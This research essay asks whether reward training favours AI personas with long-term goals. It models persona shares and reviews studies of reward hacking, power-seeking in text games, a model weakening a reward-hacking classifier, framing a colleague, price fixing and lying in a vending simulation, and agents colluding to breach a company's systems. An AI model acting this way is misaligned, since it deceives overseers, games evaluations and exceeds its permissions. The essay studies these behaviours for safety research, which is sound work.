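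Real training probably falls between the two extremes. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that models came to use the most successful ways of reasoning more often, while the success rate of each way often stayed about the same. That looks like the case of fixed characters, but the finding is about ways of reasoning, which different characters can share. A clerk can probably learn to double-check a calculation as easily as a founder can. The founder would keep an advantage only where success depends on something the clerk can't adopt without also adopting the founder's goals.

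### Characters too rare to be rewarded

Both derivations average over every answer the model could give, but a training run samples only a limited number of them. If a model plays a character once in a thousand attempts and makes 16 attempts at a prompt, the chance that the character appears at least once is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%. With the eight attempts per prompt that Barzdukas and colleagues used, the chance is 0.8%.

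A character can also appear and still gain nothing, because many methods compare an attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same prompt, and all of them may pass. A single pass can also be luck. A character that passes 70% of the time would need to appear about 84 times before its record stood out clearly from a 60% pass rate. If it appears once in a thousand attempts, that takes about 84,000 attempts.

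*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) says that many current models probably finish reward training without learning some ways of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. Pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore determine which characters reward can affect. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the writing of ambitious entrepreneurs, or tells it to act like one during training, may raise that character's weight enough for reward to affect it.

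### When a long horizon raises the score

A character's goal horizon affects its weight only through its score. A long horizon could raise the score on a long task if people who want lasting results are more careful or less likely to give up. Suppose the model earns a reward only if it completes all ten stages of a task. If the clerk completes each stage 60% of the time and the founder 70%, the clerk finishes 0.6% of tasks and the founder 2.8%. The ceiling on the founder's share rises from 11.5% to 34%, even if both characters can improve.

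But the reward here is for persistence, and clerks can be persistent too. Suppose a model starts with a mix of 90% clerks and 10% founders, 10% of the clerks and 60% of the founders are persistent, and only persistent characters finish the task. Persistent clerks then make up 9% of the starting mix and persistent founders 6%, so founders could end up with 40% of the total. If 40% of the clerks were persistent, founders would end up with only 14%. Training on long tasks would therefore favour long horizons more strongly if most of the persistent characters a model had read about were ambitious, rather than patient people who finish a hard job and then stop.

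### When a long horizon lowers the score

Carlsmith describes a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and cares whether anyone ever solves it. The model might decide that its best chance is to spend that time writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. Training would penalise this choice, because the letter earns no reward in the episode.

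A character with an outside goal may also do its work less well even when it tries hard. In another of Carlsmith's examples, two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and slow him down. Carlsmith calls a mind "messy" if its goals and abilities are mixed together like this, and "clean" if its goal could be replaced without changing its abilities. In a clean mind, a distant goal would slow the work by little more than the time spent thinking about it. Carlsmith also notes that some people work well for outside reasons, such as spies in governments they despise.

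Suppose the founder would pass 70% of the time but uses one attempt in five to write letters of this kind. Its pass rate drops to 56%, below the clerk's 60%. If neither character can improve, and the penalty is weak, the founder gradually disappears. If both can improve, its share never falls below 9.4%, because it learns to do the task instead of writing letters. Learning therefore prevents the founder's elimination as well as its takeover. We can't tell from the calculation why the letters stop. The founder may have lost interest in the distant future, or it may still care and be waiting for training to end.

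### When a long horizon makes no difference

As with written examples, most everyday requests don't distinguish a founder from a clerk. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training with a KL penalty as preserving the starting model while tilting it towards reward. If the founder and the clerk would earn the same reward for every answer they might give, the optimum keeps the starting model's mix of characters, including how often it plays one with a long horizon.

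Training with an ordinary gradient may change the mix even between characters that earn equal rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two characters tie for the highest reward and a third does worse, the ratio of the more common of the two to the other grows. Suppose a clerk starts at 60%, an equally good founder at 30%, and an incompetent third character at 10%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the clerk has about 79% and the founder about 20%, so the clerk is four times as common as the founder instead of twice. Under the natural gradient, the ratio would have stayed at two to one. Reward training could therefore shorten the typical horizon without penalising long ones, because characters with short horizons were more common at the start. If characters with long horizons were more common at the start, the typical horizon would lengthen.

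A tie also means that good scores provide no evidence about goals. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that models that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes once in use. The original post, *The behavioral selection model*, lists three kinds of AI that could all get the highest possible score. One wants reward, or something close to it. Another wants something far off, such as paperclips decades from now, and behaves well to keep its influence. The third has a collection of narrow habits and wishes that together happen to produce good scores.

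If an AI that wants reward and an AI with a long-term goal earn equal reward, other considerations determine which one training produces. There are vastly more possible long-term goals than wishes for reward, and any of them could motivate good behaviour, which favours the AI with a long-term goal. But that AI has to work out repeatedly that behaving well now serves its goal later, and training that favours fast reasoning may remove this step. An AI that only pursues reward during training might also come to want reward for its own sake, as its original goal fades from disuse. None of these arguments is quantitative, so they can't establish which AI training would produce.

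### How a goal could come to outlast the episode

So far we have assumed that the founder has a long horizon from the start. Carlsmith asks how a model could acquire a long horizon during training, when training never directly rewards it for caring about anything after the episode.

One answer is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that learns the goal of solving its mathematics problem may still have that goal after its five minutes are up. An episode is defined in calendar time during training, but a model may measure it in words or keystrokes, and a limit of 100 keystrokes doesn't correspond to any particular date. A model might also begin with a mix of impulses and later reflect on what it really wants, as some people do when they study ethics and conclude that the distant future matters enormously. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on that comparison, since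 many people never reflect like this and many who do still choose short-term goals.

The main counterargument is that a long-term goal earns no extra reward and loses reward whenever the model acts on it. Developers can increase that loss. If a model has a goal of getting gold coins over all time, they can offer it a choice between a few coins now and many after the episode, and penalise it for choosing the later coins. This works best before the model has learned that it is in training. After that, it might take the coins now to keep training from changing its long-term goal.

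Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a distant goal *because* such a goal increases reward. Suppose a model is meant to help with science but mainly wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. Training could correct this by making the model want to help. It could also make the model want to satisfy its curiosity far in the future, so that it behaves well now to be free to explore later.

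It isn't clear that training could find the second solution. Training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to improve the score, and making the model's curiosity last slightly longer might not help. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in a man's brain to turn him from someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. But a modern network has so many parameters that intuitions about which small steps are available aren't reliable, just as people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve gradually. Carlsmith doesn't rule out the possibility.

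If a model acquires distant goals by accident, they are most likely to be ones that its training text or tasks make natural. But if training builds distant goals because they improve the score, it could produce a goal that hardly any character in the text has.

### Training for long tasks

If an episode lasts a month, training directly pressures the model to care about what happens in that month. Carlsmith points out that this is very different from pressure to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and a model that sacrificed this month's reward for the sake of those galaxies would score worse.

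Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and a long-term goal requires both. He also suspects, though he admits he can't justify it, that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

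Developers who want a model to maximise a company's profit over a year can't easily wait a year for each score. They might instead have someone judge, after a short episode, whether the model's actions are likely to be profitable in the long run. The model could then learn to pursue next year's profit, even though nothing that happens next year affects its training. Or it could learn to impress the judge, whose verdict arrives within the episode. Forecasts are also less precise than results. A judge may believe that a strategy will make the company successful in three years without noticing that it will also do a lot of harm, so the reward can't distinguish a model that pursues success honestly from one that would do anything to achieve it.

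This is the clearest case in which developers would deliberately ask for a long horizon, though it need not be open-ended. The goal of a good result for this financial year would extend far beyond an hour-long training episode, but it still has an end. However, the judge would probably give the same score to a model whose goal was for the company to dominate its market forever.

### Wanting reward for its own sake

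AIs that want reward can also differ in horizon, wanting it only in the current episode or in later ones as well. One set of estimates from 2026 gives the following probabilities for near-future models, assuming they want reward in one of these ways.

| What the AI wants | Does it protect this goal from training? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | No need | 55% |
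| Reward in later episodes too | Yes | 25% |
| Reward in later episodes too | No | 20% |

To keep training from changing its goal, an AI would have to give up some chances to increase later reward.

The strongest reason for the 55% is that episodes may affect one another. Some developers reward a model, in a separate episode, for honestly reporting what it did in an earlier one. An AI that cared about later reward might hide a trick so that nobody would block it, and would then lose reward for the dishonest report. When several copies of a model work on one program, such an AI might neglect its own part to help another copy, or waste time leaving hints for future episodes. These schemes would tempt it because the future reward is near, whereas an AI that wanted paperclips would have little to gain from them in the middle of a training run. The AI that cared about later reward would therefore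 reveal its goal more often, and training would have more chances to change it.

The change could be small, because an AI that wants reward for all its copies and one that wants reward only for itself and only now differ mainly in what they count as "self", and current models may not have firm views about that. Thinking about later episodes also takes time, and an AI that thinks about them may wrongly conclude that training is over and stop behaving well.

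There are also good reasons for the other 45%. Because people usually write about an AI under its model name, a model may start out identifying with all its copies and want reward for every one of them. If episodes never affect one another, training puts little pressure on the model to narrow that wish. An AI that wants reward has also already learned a lot about how developers score it, which is most of what it needs to know to protect its goal.

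Developers' tests could also favour an AI that cares about reward beyond the current episode. If developers credibly offered a high reward for openly misbehaving, an AI that cares only about this episode would accept, and they would probably not release it. An AI that wants reward for later copies might refuse and pass the test. Horizons could change after release too, as copies pass notes that gradually spread an interest in one another's rewards. However, a wish for reward in later episodes may itself be short-lived. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to protect its goal from a change that takes effect next week.

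These figures are one person's tentative judgment, and they don't estimate how likely a model is to want reward. The reasons behind them are more informative. Many of the reasons for expecting a short horizon depend on episodes affecting one another, which developers can control. If episodes are isolated, training would hardly penalise caring about later reward, and the AI's starting idea of itself could survive. If episodes interact a lot, training would penalise that concern more often, but it would also give the AI more practice in hiding it.

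### Goals that belong to no character

In both derivations, a character that starts with zero weight stays at zero, however well it would have scored. This is a serious limitation because reward can sometimes build a goal from nothing. Marks and colleagues point to programs that learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning from random starting values, without any human games to imitate. Any goal such a program has did not come from a character in human-written text.

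A language model could also use its characters to pursue a goal that none of them has. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn a simple routine that tries out characters until one appeals to the user, even though no character wants to keep the user talking. In their other example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive users, although neither character lies.

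The horizon of a goal like this would depend on the reward. If the engagement score covers one conversation, the routine only needs to hold the user's attention until it ends. If developers also count whether the user returns next month, the routine might learn to choose characters who make people come back. Asking each character how far ahead it cares would not reveal the routine's horizon.

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several ways Agent-3, a fictional future model, might get its goals. Agent-3 might want to score highly, or it might want something that correlated with high scores in training, such as knowledge, power or resources, which are useful for almost any task. A model that came to want power because power had helped it complete tasks would have an open-ended goal, even if every task had a clear end and its training text contained no conquerors.

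Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to keep using characters anyway. A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people already has a flexible way of pursuing goals. In almost all post-training conversations, a helpful person could plausibly have given the desired replies. And training tends to adapt what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same limb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

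These reasons may weaken as reward training grows. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that imitation of human text will matter less as developers train models harder for reward. Marks and colleagues agree that a large increase in post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals of their own, especially if the models run machinery or work with kinds of data that people never handle. But they had not noticed their account getting worse at predicting models' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

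Research is divided on whether post-training teaches models anything fundamentally new. Marks and colleagues describe one study that found models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and another that found small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Both studies concern abilities, and a model could learn an entirely new skill but still, like a clerk, use it only for as long as the request lasts.

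## What reward training has been seen to amplify

Researchers have seen reward training increase cheating, lying and the pursuit of power, but they have rarely recorded how long the resulting goals last. We can sometimes infer this from the behaviour's purpose. An agent that steals a sword to win a game has no use for it once the game ends, whereas an agent that weakens next month's safety test seems to have a goal that extends to next month.

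### Power in adventure games

The first well-known result came from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 human-written text adventures in which the player reads a scene and chooses the next action from a list. Labels on the scenes record deception, killing and other harm, and how much power the player gains. Power here includes money, physical energy, social standing and influence over other people's well-being.

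Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to earn points in these games sought power and behaved unethically. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on ten of the games, training a separate agent for each. In the table, random play is set to 100 in every column except points.

| Player | Points | Power-seeking | Ethical violations | Harm to others' well-being |
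|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model with a prompt, no game training | 12.8 | 101 | 104 | 98 |

The agents trained only to earn points got about two and a half times as many as random play and sought 64% more power. But most of the extra power was unnecessary, since the agents with a penalty kept 93% of the points and sought little more power than random play. The language model, LLaMA 2 7B, scored barely better than random, so its low figures may reflect a lack of skill rather than good character. The counts are also totals for a whole game, so an agent that survived longer could get higher figures without being greedier in each scene.

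None of this power-seeking reached beyond the game. Each agent learned one game, and its rewards stopped when the game did. The agents estimated how many points each action would bring and weren't playing characters. Human writing still shaped them, because the games' authors decided what earned points. If an author rewards players for becoming king, training will favour actions that lead to it, even in an agent that isn't imitating a king.

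### Rewarding a language model for cheating

Rewarding a language model for one kind of behaviour could also strengthen other traits of the characters that tend to show it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025 with *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was for, for example by writing a program that exits before its tests can run. The researchers told models about such tricks in the prompt or through synthetic documents. They then used reward to train the models on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's production training.

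The models learned to cheat and began to misbehave in unrelated tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' values. When the researchers asked a model for help with a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to weaken the classifier 12% of the time. The classifier would not have judged that task, so weakening it could only benefit the model later.

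These models therefore expressed harmful aims and also acted on a goal that seemed to extend past the episode. It is unclear how far it extended, because a cheat who fears getting caught next week and someone who plans to take over the company in ten years would both have a reason to weaken the detector.

Inoculation worked here too. When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it didn't start misbehaving in other ways. The reward was the same with or without that statement, so reward for cheating can't have caused the wider misbehaviour on its own.

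*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports more openly ambitious answers from models fine-tuned without a reward signal. The training data were written examples of an assistant gaming harmless tasks, such as filling a thank-you note with words like "grateful" because the grader counts them. GPT-4.1 then fantasised about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown, though not every model became misaligned in this way. Establishing a dictatorship is a long-term goal, but the model only talked about it. As with insecure code, the result shows what written examples imply about a character, but we can't tell from it what a reward signal would favour.

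### The same experiment in open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic study with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models cheated consistently when the prompt described the tricks, but wider misalignment was inconsistent.

One test comes fairly close to measuring a wish for lasting influence. The model is a trading assistant at an investment firm and learns from emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules. The expansion would increase the AI's returns and influence. The model can frame a colleague for an invented violation.

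The next table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from the models that learned about the tricks only from synthetic documents and then used them.

| Model | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitoring system | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

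All four models framed a colleague more often than they gave misaligned answers to direct questions, so asking a model about its aims could fail to reveal much of what it would do. For Olmo 7B, some of the misalignment may be unrelated to cheating, because a version trained on the same tasks with the tricks disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

By framing a colleague, the AI would gain influence that outlasts the conversation, but it would also increase trading returns, which a ruthless assistant might want simply because trading is its job. Researchers could separate these motives by telling the model that another AI will replace it before the expansion. An assistant that wanted influence for itself would then have no reason to lie, while one that wanted the firm to make money still would.

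Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that cheating spread more reliably into other misbehaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. They rewarded the model for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems, and the runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly every time. Misalignment rose as cheating appeared, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including the framing test, so it can't show whether the new aims were lasting.

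Before the reward training, Jose and Stastny had also trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These models spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, they were more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, worked as intended. Models trained on them took on those views after learning to cheat.

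Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and misalignment. Goal horizons might spread through such associations too. Rewarding a model for cheating could strengthen its desire for lasting power if it has read that people who cheat usually want that, or shorten its goal horizon if it has read that they usually just want to finish early.

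Rewarding a model for cheating doesn't always make it misaligned in other ways. Other researchers rewarded Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B for cheating on a wide variety of coding tasks, without telling them about the tricks first. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. Yet their misalignment scores were about zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the one about disrupting a monitoring system, as it had before training. This held even when the training prompt described cheating as a sign of a misaligned model. Fine-tuning on written examples did make both models broadly misaligned.

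The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks without changing their general disposition. Another suggestion is that recent training text contains many coding agents that cheat but aren't otherwise malicious. If so, rewarding a model for cheating may now strengthen a character that only wants its tests to pass, where it would once have strengthened a malicious one.

### Reward against a taught character

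Developers can also teach a model a character and then see how reward training changes it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught GPT-OSS 20B a constitution of five rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. On one set of tasks that can't be solved honestly, the same reward training raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the reward-trained original. Extreme misalignment stayed near zero in all the models.

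The researchers wrote versions of the constitution that gave different reasons for the same rules. One derived the rules from loyalty to America and justified the rule against harm as a way to protect America's lead in AI, an aim with no obvious endpoint. Another gave no reason for the rules except that the constitution assigned them. After reward training, models taught these two versions cheated about equally often.

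The models' preference for American companies often faded during later reward training, even when the constitution was still part of the reward. A preference for certain cheeses, which the constitution also taught, mostly survived. Reward training therefore didn't visibly favor the lasting purpose, and one sign of that purpose weakened. This is only weak evidence about goal horizons, because a model can choose an American company without wanting America to lead for decades, and the researchers taught each version only once.

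In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. These excuses concern the request at hand rather than a distant goal.

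### Tests that read like stories

Some of the evidence for long horizons comes from scenarios that resemble fiction. In the test about disrupting a monitoring system, an AI learns that its developers are about to install a system that can detect any misalignment, and it finds information it could use for blackmail. Many stories about AI have a similar plot. A Claude model named paperclips when a prompt mentioned a secret goal, so a model in this kind of scenario may also behave as it expects a fictional AI to behave.

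Jose and Stastny's results give some reason to doubt this test in particular. Their synthetic documents made models fail it more often before any reward training, perhaps just because the documents frequently discuss misbehaving AI. The documents did not make models fail their other tests more often.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model answered correctly 80% of the time when the UK AI Security Institute asked it which of two conversations was a test. Yet the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of the institute's simulated interactions. A model that recognises a test could behave worse than usual because it is playing along with a story, or better because it expects someone to check.

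The comparison with models that haven't learned to cheat is therefore more informative than the raw percentages, because both kinds of model face the same scene. If models frame colleagues more often after learning to cheat, the training has changed something about them. But they could simply be readier to play the villain when a scene invites it, and they might not pursue lasting power during routine accounting work.

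### Behaviour that ends with the score

In other examples, the goals look much shorter-term. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The agents had also begun to address reviewers who were not mentioned in their instructions. Neither habit suggests that the agents had a goal extending beyond the point when they received the score.

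The finished Claude Opus 4.6 showed more serious misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, where Andon Labs, an outside tester, had it run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model tried to fix prices with other players, suggesting $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also lied to suppliers about exclusivity and exploited a player in a desperate situation. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund but didn't send it. In its reasoning about whether to pay, the model went back and forth, writing that "every dollar counts" and that a false excuse would be dishonest, and leaned towards spending the time on finding cheaper suppliers instead.

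The model's goal came from its prompt, which defined success solely as the bank balance after one year and included the instruction to "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic isn't certain how much this wording contributed, but warns developers to be careful with such instructions. It reports that its wider investigations found no evidence of hidden goals. Andon Labs did not train the model in the simulation, so the results show what a trained model will do for an assigned goal, but can't show that the model learned that goal from reward.

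The behaviour persisted in a later model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in the simulation. The model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

In both cases the assigned goal ends with the simulated year, although a character may also want other things. Marks and colleagues mention an earlier Claude model that, while running a vending business, promised to deliver goods in person and claimed to be wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might want to keep the shop going, and the model's behavior in the last few days of the simulation could help to show whether it wants that too. A model that cares only about the final balance should stop buying stock it can't sell in time and stop protecting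 its reputation, while one that has come to care about the business might keep the machine full for January.

A real incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want to learn how the test was scored more than they wanted to steal the answers. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

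That motive ends when the score arrives, but some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and some arranged for others to receive information after their own runs had ended. An agent that cared only about its own score in its own run would have no reason to do either. But agents acting as recruiters often approached those with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose, so some volunteers gave up little. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Their sense of self or their loyalties may have extended to other agents, but they were all working on the same test over a few days.

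OpenAI calls the main model in the incident "highly-persistent". An agent that never gives up on an impossible task can work for days, recruit others and break rules, even if it would want nothing more once it succeeded. The Meeseeks in *Rick and Morty* behave much like this when they can't fix a man's golf swing. So the length of the campaign and the damage it did are not good evidence of lasting ambition. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, so we also can't attribute it to reward.

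### An experiment on roles and task length

No published experiment appears to vary task length or the model's role during reward training and then test for goals that outlast the episode. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) is related but studies ethics, not goal horizons. It uses reward to train language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In one condition, a second model also scores their moral reasoning. The study then tries to undermine the trained models with persona prompts, so the role changes during testing rather than training.

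A direct experiment would have to separate ambition from persistence, so it would need at least four characters: a persistent clerk, a clerk who gives up easily, and a founder of each kind. Researchers could fine-tune an open model to play each of them a quarter of the time. Each character would have its own harmless habit, such as mentioning a particular animal, as in *Story Imprinting*. The habit would earn no reward, but it would let researchers count how often each character appears during reward training.

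They would then reward one group of models on short tasks and another on long ones, using a program to check the results. Suppose the persistent characters complete each stage of a task 90% of the time and the others 80%. If all four characters can improve and the penalty for drifting is weak, each character's final share is roughly proportional to its starting pass rate.

| Character | Final share, one-stage tasks | Final share, ten-stage tasks |
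|---|---|---|
| Persistent clerk | 26% | 38% |
| Persistent founder | 26% | 38% |
| Clerk who gives up easily | 24% | 12% |
| Founder who gives up easily | 24% | 12% |

Long tasks strongly favour persistence in this example, but founders still make up half of the mix. If ambition raised the persistent founder's success rate to 92% per stage, that character would make up about 44% of the mix on the ten-stage tasks, and the persistent clerk 35%. The experiment should test for this gap between the two persistent characters.

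It would be simpler to tell the model in its prompt that it is a clerk or a founder, and remove the prompt for the tests. But the prompt might work as an inoculation, so that the model doesn't act like a founder without it. The researchers could compare both methods. In either case, the training prompts should not mention profits, power or the future, because then the model would just be following a goal that someone gave it.

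For the tests, researchers could adapt the librarian scenario, which needs no monitoring system or blackmail. A model with a spare hour before another system replaces it could either improve the catalogue for later readers or try to secure its own position. A model that keeps working regardless of purpose might do both, so some versions should include busywork that benefits nobody.

To isolate the effect of reward, the researchers could train some models on the same tasks with random rewards, and fine-tune others on written copies of the successful attempts. If the copies lengthened the model's horizon as much as the rewards did, the examples alone would explain the change. They should also test every model before reward training begins, because teaching it the four characters could change its horizon.

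Each condition would need several training runs. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B twice in the same way, and the model framed a colleague 65% of the time after one run and 39% after the other. With only two runs in each of two conditions, both runs in the condition predicted to score higher would beat both runs in the other by chance one time in six. With five runs in one condition and four in the other, as in Jose and Stastny's comparison, such a complete separation would happen by chance one time in 126. Their reward training took just 24 steps per run, so a small team could probably do that many runs, at least for the short tasks.
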